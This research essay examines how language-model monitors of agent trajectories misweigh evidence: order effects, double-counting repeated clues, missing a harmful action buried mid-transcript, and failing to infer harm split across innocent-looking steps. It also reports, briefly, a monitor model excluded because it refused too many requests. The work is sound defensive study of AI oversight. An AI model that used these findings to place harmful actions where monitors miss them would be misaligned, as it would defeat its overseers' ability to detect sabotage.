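According to the primacy theorem, reordering some text will change the probability of some output for any such model. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that position matters. The change could be tiny, and it need not favor early text, since a model that always favored the latest clue would also satisfy the theorem.

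The argument that the beginning has a specific advantage relies on a lemma that earlier tokens always receive more total attention than later ones. The lemma's proof works if every token spreads its attention evenly, but not in general. In a sequence of three tokens, for example, the first can attend only to itself. If the second gives 90% of its attention to itself and 10% to the first, and the third gives 80% to the second and 10% each to the first and itself, the second token receives a total of 1.7 and the first only 1.2.

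Another theorem concerns anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. According to the theorem, an answer always contains some information about a number placed before the question. The theorem's assumptions about attention are not enough to prove this, because a model that answers "no" to everything can attend to the number without using it.

The last theorem concerns the computation needed to remove order effects by averaging a model's answers over every possible order. For the ten payment oddities, that would take 3,628,800 readings. A random sample needs far fewer, and with 100 orders the expected error in a probability is at most 0.05. Other methods need no averaging. If a program sorts the clues alphabetically before the model reads them, every original order gives the same input and therefore the same verdict. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024)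 and *Set-LLM* (2025) instead change the model's attention mask and position encoding so that the order of the parts doesn't affect its output. Neither approach guarantees that the model gives each clue the right weight.

The claimed necessity matters little in practice for models that reason at length, because their reasoning comes after the whole record and can refer to any part of it. They can therefore list the clues and add up their weights. Some reordering may still change the output slightly, but the theorem sets no minimum size for that change. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation on short anchoring questions, so their results are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

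Direct tests suggest that reasoning reduces position effects. Li and colleagues found that it made DeepSeek-V3.2 less sensitive to the correct option's position, and they call reasoning models almost immune to position bias. Longer reasoning usually had a similar effect in Guiomar and colleagues' button game. However, all of these tests used short inputs. On a record of 500,000 tokens, rereading will help only if the model finds what it missed before.

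### Primacy that depends on the wording

Even when a position effect always points the same way, its size can vary widely. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave the small model Gemma 4-e4b two short documents that disagreed, for example about whether to manage a project with Agile or Waterfall. Fitch swapped both the order of the documents and the answer each recommended. The swaps matter because models are biased toward some words. In a pilot without the full set of swaps, that bias alone produced a false effect of 6.9 decibans.

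The model favored the first document on average in all ten versions of the test. Moving a document from second place to first changed the log-odds of its answer by between 1.5 and 7.7 decibans, depending on the wording. The largest change exceeded the combined effect of two clues that each double the odds. The effect was largest when the documents had neutral labels and were identical except for the answer, and smaller when the wording varied.

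How the documents presented their sources mattered more than their position. In one version, Fitch used both headings and text to describe one document as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update. This framing had about four times as much influence as the order. The study covers only one model and 13 pairs of project-management words, and choosing between two conflicting documents is simpler than adding up many clues. But it shows that an operator cannot measure a position effect with one prompt and apply the same correction everywhere.

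### When each effect appears

Length also affects which end has the advantage. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites earlier findings that primacy is strongest when the relevant content is in the first half of the context window, while recency dominates in longer inputs. The findings so far suggest the following pattern:

| Condition | Effect it favors | Evidence |
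|---|---|---|
| Two short, conflicting documents with nearly identical wording | Primacy | Fitch |
| A long list of candidates in one prompt | Primacy in one model | *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* |
| Training on recall of whole lists | Primacy in left-to-right models | Salvatore and colleagues |
| Training on recall of the latest items | Recency | Salvatore and colleagues |
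| A question after the documents instead of before them | Recency in a state-space model | Behera and colleagues |
| An input that fills much of the context window | Recency | *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* |

A monitor that reads a long record before it gets the question meets the last two conditions, so recency seems the more likely problem. This is only a guess, because the model and the prompt can change the result.

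### Six clues in two orders

A modest discount is enough to reverse a monitor's decision. Suppose a monitor flags a run when the evidence reaches 10 decibans, and six independent clues have the weights below. One of them, a signed order that matches the invoice, is evidence of innocence. The correct total is 15 decibans regardless of the order in which the clues appear, so the monitor should flag the run.

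Now suppose the monitor has a primacy effect. It gives the first clue its full proper weight, the second 80% of its proper weight, the third 64%, and so on, multiplying the share by 0.8 each time. The table compares the order shown, from top to bottom, with its reverse.

| Clue | Correct weight | Counted in this order | Counted in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment split below the signature limit | +8 | +8.00 | +2.62 |
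| Changed bank details | +5 | +4.00 | +2.05 |
| Payment on the day of the invoice | +3 | +1.92 | +1.54 |
| No website | +2 | +1.02 | +1.28 |
| Approval "by phone" | +1 | +0.41 | +0.80 |
| Signed order that matches the invoice | -4 | -1.31 | -4.00 |
| Total | +15 | +14.04 | +4.29 |

The monitor flags the run when the clues come in one order and clears it when they come in the other. If it discounted earlier clues instead of later ones, the two totals would swap. With a factor of 95% instead of 80%, the totals would be 14.9 and 11.6, and the monitor would flag the run in both orders. Small position effects therefore matter mainly when a run's total is near the threshold, as it often is when the clues are weak.

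### When the order is evidence

In a real trajectory, the order of events can itself be a clue. An email from the head of finance asking for an immediate payment explains a payment that follows it, but may be a cover story if it arrives after the payment. An agent that splits a payment to stay below an approval limit looks more deliberate if it opened the list of limits before the split rather than after.

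The order of two actions can be weighed like any other evidence. Suppose that, among agents that both open the list and split a payment, 90% of the dishonest ones open the list first, compared with 50% of the honest ones. Opening the list first then adds 2.6 decibans to the evidence for dishonesty, and splitting the payment first subtracts 7. A monitor that gave the same verdict in both cases would be ignoring useful evidence.

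Shuffling the steps of a record is not always a fair test of a monitor. It can change what the evidence means or create impossible records in which a database replies before the agent sends its query. A fairer test would list the clues with their original step numbers and shuffle only the list. The step numbers would still show which events happened first, so any change in the monitor's verdict would come from the order in which it read the clues. To test a full record, testers could move a clue only between places where its timing makes no difference. For example, they could move the agent's discovery of a missing website to any point before the first payment.

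## Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the payments agent tries to pay the new supplier, and the bank's system replies that the account name does not match. The reply appears in the tool log. The agent quotes it in its reasoning, repeats it in a summary at step 250, and emails the supplier to ask for new bank details. The monitor now has four passages about one failed payment. If the mismatch doubles the odds of fraud, a monitor that counts each passage separately multiplies the odds by 16.

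The later change to the supplier's bank details, which looked like a separate oddity in the original list, adds very little evidence once the monitor has counted the mismatch. Almost any agent that saw the error would have updated the details, whether it was honest or not.

Repetition can also work in the agent's favor. If the agent writes that someone approved a payment "by phone", then repeats this in a note and in the monthly report, the monitor still has only the agent's claim as evidence of the approval.

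Neither an exact copy of the error message nor a rewording of it adds evidence, though a careless rewording can turn "name does not match" into "fraudulent account". If the agent tries again the next day and gets the same error, that is a new observation, but it probably has the same cause as the first, such as a typing mistake. The second error should count as some evidence, but less than an independent clue of the same kind.

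Agents that keep notes for later use can unintentionally store the same fact many times. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) stored an outdated answer in four memory systems and retrieved it six times. When the systems only read the note, its share of the search results hardly changed. When they also wrote a new note after each retrieval, as many agents do, notes derived from the old answer took up much more of the results in all four systems. After the researchers added a verified correction, the old notes kept competing with it, and their share stayed nearly flat over 30 further searches.

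### Six reports from two sources

Testers need to know the right answer to tell whether a model overcounts. Shao and colleagues, whose exact values for dependent reports appeared earlier, also tested language models on such reports. The models estimated the probability of a hidden yes-or-no fact, starting from 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each supplied three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right.

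The researchers varied the correlation between the errors of reports from one source. At a correlation of 0, the source is always right, and each report independently garbles its answer 35% of the time. At 1, the source is wrong 35% of the time, and all three reports repeat its answer. At 0.3, the source is right about 75% of the time, and each report garbles its answer about 20% of the time. In all three cases, a single report is right 65% of the time.

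A single report is therefore equally strong evidence in every version, but the strength of three agreeing reports varies between versions. The table shows how strong three agreeing reports from one source are as evidence, and the correct probability of "yes" when all six reports are "yes" and the starting probability is 50%.

| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability if all six say "yes" |
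|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 97.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89.2% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 82.9% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 77.5% |

The prompt gave the models everything they needed to calculate the answer: the starting probability, the error rates, the correlation and which reports shared a source. Across 2,976 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 was off by more than a tenth of a percentage point in only two, and GPT-6.1 Sol in only one.

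When a source's three reports were faithful repeats, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of 1. It also gave three independent reports a weight of 3.9, so some of its error is the general overreaction that other experiments found. But it overweighted the independent reports by only about 30%, while it gave the repeats nearly three times the weight they deserved.

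GPT-6 Luna had the opposite problem. In just over half of its answers, it returned the starting probability without adjusting it for the reports.

Some of the difference between these models comes from how much they could work out before answering. Opus and Sol reasoned at a low setting, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, though Haiku could still write out some working. When the researchers told the models not to show any working in a follow-up, Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Limiting a monitor to one-word answers to save money may therefore make it overcount evidence.

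### When "count each source once" helps

Shao and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to tell the models to use only the earliest of the three reports from each source. They measured each model's error as the average squared difference between its probability and the correct one, which is also how far the error raises the model's expected Brier score above the best possible.

| Correlation within a source | Error from following the rule exactly | Haiku's error without the instruction | Haiku's error with it |
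|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Opus and Sol followed the rule exactly in every case, which made their estimates worse whenever the correlation was below 1. If all six reports say "yes" and are independent, the correct probability is 97.6%, but a model that discards four of them gives 77.5%. For independent reports, the best possible Brier score was 0.133, and the instruction raised both models' scores to 0.177, about what they would have scored if the four discarded reports really had been copies.

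Haiku followed the instruction about equally well at both extremes, but the instruction helped only when the reports were copies. Counting each source once is exactly right in that case, so the instruction nearly eliminated a large error. When the reports were independent, it replaced a moderate error with a larger one.

Luna mostly did not apply the rule, but its error still fell slightly, from 0.079 to 0.065, when the reports were independent. The instruction apparently moved its estimates slightly away from the starting probability. At the other correlations, its improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

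Some of the added error comes from keeping only each source's earliest report. If a source says "yes" once and then "no" twice, the rule keeps the "yes". Giving each source one vote for its majority answer would cut the error for independent reports from about 0.045 to 0.019. The researchers calculated this but did not test whether models would follow such a rule. They did test a less strict note, which said that copies add nothing and that different reports from one source should count as much as their origin warrants. The note never did noticeable harm, but it helped very little. Listing the reports under source headings had almost no effect on the average error.

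### Copies and new wordings

Most readers are never told how correlated their sources are. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), four models judged whether claims about invented people were true, so they had no background knowledge to rely on. The models saw one news report, three identical reports from different outlets, or three differently worded reports. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. The models accepted true claims at nearly the same rates, as they should have, since nothing in the prompt distinguished true claims from false ones.

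| Model | One report | Three copies | Three wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models counted copies of a report as further evidence, and the warning did not change this. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a single report so much weight that copies could add little. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, three copies made no statistically significant difference, but three different wordings of the same report did.

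A forced choice between "true" and "false" could exaggerate the effect, so the researchers also allowed the answer "unsure". Phi4 answered "true" 33% of the time after one report and 96% after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 11% after one report to 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded versions. Almost all the remaining answers were "unsure", so repetition mainly shifted answers from "unsure" to "true".

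Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to new wording is understandable, since three newspapers that describe an event differently may each have checked it. But different wording in an agent's record isn't evidence of separate checks, because the agent rewords a fact every time it reasons about it or writes a summary, without checking it again.

More copies do not always strengthen the effect, as Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten identical reports than after three. Llama also accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it was responding to the variety of outlet names. A monitor that responds the same way might overcount a fact more when it appears in a tool log, an email and a summary than when it appears three times in the same log. However, these four models are well behind the current best, which might well ignore such differences.

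The way a text is divided into records can change how much weight a model gives it, even when the words stay the same. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) showed four small models 160 words of evidence from a single document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text without changing the words or their order raised the probability the models gave the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. In an agent's trajectory, the logging software sets the record boundaries, so a database reply that arrives in four chunks might carry more weight than the same reply in one piece.

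### Recognizing a shared source without using it

A model can identify that two documents share a source and still count both as separate evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical trials, which often produce several publications. One claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then received either a later analysis of the same patients or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

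When the researchers asked which of the two came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten calls. It did the same for two other claims, about asthma and kidney disease. But when they asked it in separate calls to combine the evidence, it marked the second publication from the same trial as independent support in all 15 calls, five for each claim. It handled exact repeats and empty updates correctly in all 45 calls, so it made the mistake only when the second document differed from the first.

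The two questions were in separate conversations, so GPT-5.5 could not see its own correct answer when it combined the evidence. It may have done so without checking where the second paper came from. Other results in the study fit this explanation. For two further claims, the researchers supplied trial identifiers and told the model to combine evidence by trial. The error then fell from four calls in five to none for each claim, and GPT-5.5 still credited the independent trial every time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the error in every call even with this help.

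The experiment covers few medical claims, and repeated calls with the same text are little evidence of how common the error is. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap in 500 invented scenarios where messengers relay conflicting observations, such as where a package is. Changing one thing at a time, they repeated a report, then had a second messenger relay the same observation, and finally gave the second messenger a separate observation. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the models' choices toward the reported answer in the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

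| Model | Repeating the report | A second messenger, same observation | A separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | -23.0 | -1.3 | +42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +4.3 | +14.0 | +26.0 |

The first two numbers should be close to zero, and for GPT-5.4 they are. Claude Opus 4.7 gave real weight to repetition alone, although it correctly answered 97% of direct questions about where reports came from. GPT-6 Sol was less likely to accept a report after receiving it twice. The correct values in the last column are unknown because the scenarios do not specify how reliable an observation is.

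GPT-6 Sol's result also depended on what else was in the prompt. When another part of the study also varied the sources' track records, Sol followed those almost completely, and whether the reports were independent made a difference of less than one point. Testing one kind of clue by itself may therefore not predict how a monitor treats that clue in a record with many others.

Models can also fail to use the results of checks that don't involve shared sources. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve models proposed answers to problems and separately asked whether those answers were valid. On logic puzzles, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence. The researchers could read the result of the check from a Llama model's internal signals, but strengthening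 that signal hardly changed the model's final answer, whereas it did change the answer in a Gemma model. A monitor asked whether two clues share a source may therefore answer correctly without that answer affecting the suspicion score.

### Finding dependence that nobody has labeled

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol's nearly perfect results show that leading models can combine evidence when the prompt states how the pieces are related. A monitor first has to work out these relations itself, for example that the failed payment and the changed bank details belong together, or that the summary at step 250 repeats the log.

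In an exploratory follow-up, Shao and colleagues tested a modest loss of information. They withheld the correlation and error rates and described the dependence only in words, on a four-level scale. Opus, which had matched the exact answer in all 998 of these cases when given the numbers, now matched it in 319, and Sol matched it in 435. Nobody can compute an exact answer without the numbers, and both models still gave more weight to less dependent reports, so the misses were not a failure of reasoning. The prompt still stated which reports shared a source, which a monitor would have to discover.

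Sometimes a monitor cannot tell from the text whether two lines come from the same event. Liu and colleagues prove that a reader can always recover the correct grouping from text alone only if different groupings never produce identical text. Suppose a record contains the line "account name does not match" twice, one minute apart. The bank may have checked the account twice, or the logging software may have printed one reply twice. If the record looks the same either way, no monitor can tell which happened, however capable it is. A request number next to each line would show which happened.

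Where the text does contain hints, software can find some of them. Metales and colleagues tested a standard detector that looks for shared runs of words. It linked 92% of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. Their second method compares names, numbers and other specific details. It recognized 81% to 91% of the reworded articles, depending on the model, and wrongly linked one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

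But it found only 17% of the cases in which a journalist had written up a story from the same source as another outlet, usually adding some names and figures. An agent's summaries are probably more like the machine rewordings than the journalists' stories, because the agent has little to add. Clues with a common cause are harder to detect, since the failed payment and the new bank details share no distinctive wording except the supplier's name, which also appears in many unrelated steps.

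A detector that misses a small share of copies can let a repeated claim pass as two sources. If it catches each copy 92% of the time and its misses are independent, at least one of ten copies will get through 57% of the time (1 - 0.92¹⁰). A rule that requires two separate sources would then accept the claim more often than not.

### Agreement between several readers

The same problem arises when an operator asks several models for an opinion and counts their votes. Ten monitors that read the same misleading summary do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents sharing one feed accepted a rumor more than half the time after a majority vote. A judge with access to the original material did not bring the rate below half either.

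*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) calculates how overconfident a simple formula becomes when it counts the same evidence repeatedly. The formula combined 16 estimates that all came from one piece of evidence. The ranges it gave contained the true value 40% of the time when it treated the estimates as independent, and 86% of the time when it accounted for their shared origin.

Monitors can also share errors that are not in the record. Kawada and Kellis found that models are more easily persuaded by the kinds of mistakes they tend to make themselves. If a monitor runs on the same model as the agent, the agent's explanation may seem convincing because the monitor would have produced it too. Its agreement should then count for less than a different model's, and asking it five times would hardly help.

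### Dismissing real corroboration

A monitor that discounts repeated entries too heavily will discard good evidence. The two halves of the split bill look like duplicates, so a filter that removes similar entries, or a monitor that treats the second payment as a repeat, would lose one of the best clues in the record.

Comparing names and numbers to find duplicate evidence is especially risky in agent trajectories. It could wrongly merge two independent checks of one payment, because both include the same supplier, invoice and amount. The method works well for news because independent reports usually include different witnesses and figures.

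Models make this error too. In Metales and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim after a note about the reports' shared source. But three copies of a report are worth exactly as much as one, and the model had accepted 64% of the same claims after a single report. It also rejected every true claim about invented people. The model had treated the note as a warning against the claim, rather than as information about how to count the reports. In another experiment, the same researchers added a false note describing three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story. Acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, although the reports had not changed.

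When Liu and colleagues merged passages from four separate sources into one record, the passages lost 9 to 32 percentage points of influence, roughly as much as splitting had added for a single source. Merely stating where documents came from can cause a smaller loss. According to Shao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such statements could weaken the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or at most about half a deciban. A loss that small matters only if it happens to many clues.

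Overcounting makes an agent that explains itself at length look more suspicious than a terse one that did the same things. Undercounting makes an agent look less suspicious than it should when its separate oddities happen to resemble each other. An instruction against one error can cause the other, so operators should test for both with the model and prompt they intend to use.

### The missing test on agent trajectories

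None of these experiments used a monitor that reads an agent's trajectory for signs of harm. *Memory Echo* most closely resembles how agents repeat themselves, but Li and colleagues measured whether an agent answered questions correctly. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a model to judge the work of search agents. One prompt covers whether the agent's answer relies on at least two sources and treats their independence as a separate question. But the judge grades the agent's use of evidence, so the study does not test whether the judge itself counts a clue twice.

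The experiments also used short texts, mostly a handful of reports on one question. In a record of 500,000 tokens, the original error message and its repetition in a summary may be hundreds of steps apart. This distance might reduce overcounting because the monitor misses some mentions, or increase it because the monitor no longer connects a reworded mention with the original.

Testers could measure double counting with records they already have. They could take a trajectory with one weak clue, add three more mentions of it, and check whether the suspicion score rises, which it shouldn't. For comparison, they could add three separate observations instead, which should raise the score. The extra mentions would have to appear in tool logs or automatic summaries. If they appeared in the agent's own reasoning, they could be new evidence, because an agent that keeps pointing out a problem is less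 likely to be hiding it.

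## What monitors miss when they read a whole transcript

The simplest monitor reads the whole trajectory in one call. Its prompt contains a list of harms, such as sabotage, deception or weakened security, then the trajectory and some advice on what not to flag. The monitor outputs yes or no, or a suspicion score. OpenAI has monitored its internal coding agents this way, showing a GPT-5.4 monitor everything the agents saw and did, including their reasoning.

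A monitor that reads the whole transcript has the advantage of access to every clue, as long as the transcript fits in the model's context window. But tests on long transcripts show that monitors can overlook even a blatant act.

### One harmful action in 800,000 tokens

In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors that read whole transcripts. They built two test sets using clean records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

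For one set of transcripts, the researchers added a harmful command to one of the agent's tool calls. The command either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran an outside script. Anyone who saw it alone would object to it. The second, subtler set uses records from a benchmark called MonitorBench in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. The researchers added clean records either before these or both before and after them.

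The prompt resembled one Anthropic uses to check records after the fact, and required the model to begin its response with "true" or "false". The researchers adjusted the wording for each model until the model flagged under 2% of clean transcripts. They did not measure that rate precisely, so they trusted comparisons of one model at two transcript lengths more than comparisons between models.

After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the three models missed the firewall attacks 2 to 30 times as often as when they read the original records alone. The blatant commands also became harder to find, and no model caught all of them in the long records.

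Detection was worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the transcript, the same U-shape that older models showed with sets of documents. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall record and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the cases. If such a monitor flags 2% of clean runs, the operator learns almost nothing from a verdict of "no harm", because it multiplies the odds of wrongdoing by 0.95/0.98, a drop of about 0.13 decibans.

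Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning lost much less, probably because it could list suspicious actions before giving its verdict. A larger reasoning budget did not always help. Opus 4.6 left it unused, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it when the harmless text came before the firewall record.

### Reminders, repeated checks and training

The models could usually identify a planted command as harmful if the transcript stopped right after it, so the text that followed evidently made them miss it in the full transcript. Martin and Roger tried three remedies.

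The researchers first inserted a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for harmful actions. This helped with the blatant commands but not with the firewall records that had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. A reminder may lead the model to judge each call while it is still recent, which is enough for a command that looks wrong by itself. It would help less with an action that looks wrong only compared with the rest of the task.

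The researchers also ran the monitor at several points in the record, each time on everything up to that point. More frequent checks caught more harm, because some check was likely to come soon after the harmful action, but they also require much more reading. Checking the payments run after each of its 500 steps would mean reading about 125 million tokens, 250 times as many as a single reading. Checking every fifty steps would mean reading 5.5 times as many tokens as a single reading. An operator can reduce the computation by storing the results for text the monitor has already processed.

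Repeated checks also raise the false positive rate for the whole run, so the operator would need a stricter threshold. Recent clues can still be weak. When the payments agent registers a supplier without a website at step 61, that clue provides only 3 decibans of evidence, even if the check runs at step 62.

The third remedy was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on records of 65,000 tokens. Training on records with planted one-line attacks made the model much better at finding similar commands but produced no statistically significant gain on the firewall records. The researchers also tried computer-generated logs, including a list of company spending and a policy on whose purchases needed approval. Training on these logs helped slightly with the planted commands but made the model worse on the firewall records.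 More varied logs did not help. Martin and Roger consider neither kind of data good enough for training a real monitor.

All of this concerns noticing one thing in a long text. Martin and Roger point out that each harmful action took up only a short stretch of the record, and they expect that harm spread over many steps could be even harder to detect. They also made their long records by joining separate sessions, so most of the harmless text was unrelated to the harmful task, unlike the hundreds of similar invoices in a real payments run.

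Newer monitors do well on the standard sabotage benchmarks. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks, some with a hidden side task, and had monitors rate every step from 0 to 100 after reading the record up to that point. The monitors could not see the agent's reasoning. The best monitor had an AUROC of 97.7% on SHADE-Arena and 97.6% on BashArena, two sets of simulated workplaces. Every step after the agent first worked on its side task counted as sabotage, so the monitor had to keep its scores high through later steps that looked normal. But each run with a side task had a first step that openly served it. The researchers had to leave Claude Opus 5.5 out of one comparison because it blocked too many requests, which is a problem for operators who want a verdict on every run.

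### Harm spread over several requests

A few studies test whether monitors can infer a harmful purpose from steps that each look harmless. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues wrote 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud, disinformation and harassment. They divided the harmful goals into subtasks that seemed innocent, showed these to monitors, and asked whether the user's intent was malicious.

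The best monitor was right 86% of the time, though with only 50 tasks, chance alone could move that figure by several points. Monitors were significantly more accurate when they saw the harmful goal stated outright, so they could recognize the goal as harmful but often failed to infer it from its parts. Accuracy dropped sharply when unrelated harmless subtasks were mixed in. Simple prompt changes and votes among several monitors did not reliably help, and more capable models were not consistently better.

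Those models date from early 2025. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used a larger dataset that Chen and colleagues released later. It has 582 harmful goals, each divided into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless sequences for comparison. The language model Gemma 4 played the agent and made up the results of its tool calls. In one record, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, decides to send it at message 25, and forwards the stolen passwords at message 68.

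The researchers then compared monitors that read different amounts of the record. The table shows the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The third column gives the share of harmful runs caught when the monitor could flag at most 10% of innocent runs. The last column gives the share of harmful runs in which the monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal, using the threshold that maximized this share.

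| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Harmful runs caught | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole history, for the intent of all tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole history, for the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |

A monitor that saw one message at a time caught 78% of the harmful runs, so most of them contained at least one message that looked bad by itself. Showing the monitor the history cut the share of missed runs from 22% to about 4%, which is fairly good evidence that a model can combine clues from several steps of a short record. The payments case is harder because its clues are weaker and scattered among hundreds of routine steps.

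Nearly all of the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues checked a sample and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag is wrong by their definition, but someone adding up weak clues might defend it because preparation is also evidence.

Flags are harder to defend when the agent refused to do harm. The researchers copied harmful runs up to a harmful request and had the agent refuse it. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors told to judge its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the runs on most models. The monitor that judged overall intent scored the refusals themselves between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 on all but one model. Its scores apparently depended more on the harmful subject than on what the agent did.

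The same weakness appeared in a test where the harmful instruction was in a tool result, such as an email, rather than in the user's requests. Every record contained the instruction, and the agent followed it in some and refused in others. The monitor that judged overall intent had an AUROC of 0.521, close to guessing, while the one that judged the agent's latest action scored 0.985. Both read the whole history, so the difference came from what they were prompted to judge.

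### Telling the monitor what to check

A monitor given a general list of harms may have no way to check for them. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested this with an assistant that serves many customers. In each session, the assistant states one personal detail, and the monitor has to decide whether that detail belongs to a different customer.

In the easiest version, the leaked detail was of the wrong kind, as in "your delivery address is O+". A 20-line program that checked each value against a list caught every leak and raised no false alarms. Nine language models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean sessions cleared. Guessing would score 50%. In a further comparison, telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for its field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. These were older models, from Llama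 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and a current one might well notice a blood type in an address field without help. Still, these models already knew what an address looks like and needed only to be told to check.

In the hardest version, the customer's own detail and the leaked one came at random from the same list of plausible values. Clean and leaking sessions then looked identical, and every model was at chance, as it had to be. Xu gives the general limit for a monitor that reads one record:

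highest balanced accuracy = 1/2 + D/2

D is the total variation distance between guilty and innocent records, which is the largest gap any flagging rule can achieve between the share of guilty records it flags and the share of innocent ones. In the payments example, where 2% of steps are odd under fraud and 1% otherwise, the best rule flags runs with eight or more odd steps. It flags about 78% of dishonest runs and 13% of honest ones, so D is 0.65, and no monitor, however capable, can exceed 82.5% balanced accuracy without better clues.

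A specific question can also reduce false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested activation probes and prompted them with a question after each step. In the long BashArena runs, they had to ask about a hidden side task because less specific questions produced false positives. But an operator can only name harms that someone has thought of. The instruction "Compare how quickly the agent pays each supplier" would help a monitor find the same-day payment, but not the deleted spreadsheet.

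### When most flags are wrong

Suppose that one run in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones. Among a million runs, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 19,998 of the 999,900 innocent runs, so only about one in 220 flagged runs is harmful.

Catching more of the harmful runs would barely change this. If the monitor caught 95% of them, about one flag in 210 would be right. Halving the false positive rate to 1% instead would make about one flag in 112 right. For half of all flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent run in 11,000. To be 95% sure of a rate that low, testers would need roughly 33,000 innocent runs without a false alarm, compared with 299 for a rate of 1%.

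A base rate of one in 10,000 is plausible. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Even if there were only 10 million trajectories, that is one moderate alert per 10,000, and many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. A monitor that wrongly flagged 2% of those 10 million trajectories would have raised 200,000 false alarms.

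These figures do not show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, which is reassuring, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice. AISI is more cautious about the monitor it uses to find cheating in its tests of AI models. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, even after revising the monitor several times to reduce false positives and checking it against cheating that people had found by hand.

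Harmful runs are far more common in published tests than the base rate above. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. Between 16% and 86% of the test cases were compromised or abnormal, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The paper then tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor prompt that gives a model the user's request and the agent's actions so far. The model judges whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set, and the monitor flags the run if any action does. The last column assumes that 2% of runs are hijacked, which is still 200 times the base rate above.

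| Model and test set | AUROC | Hijacked runs flagged | Innocent runs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDrift | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
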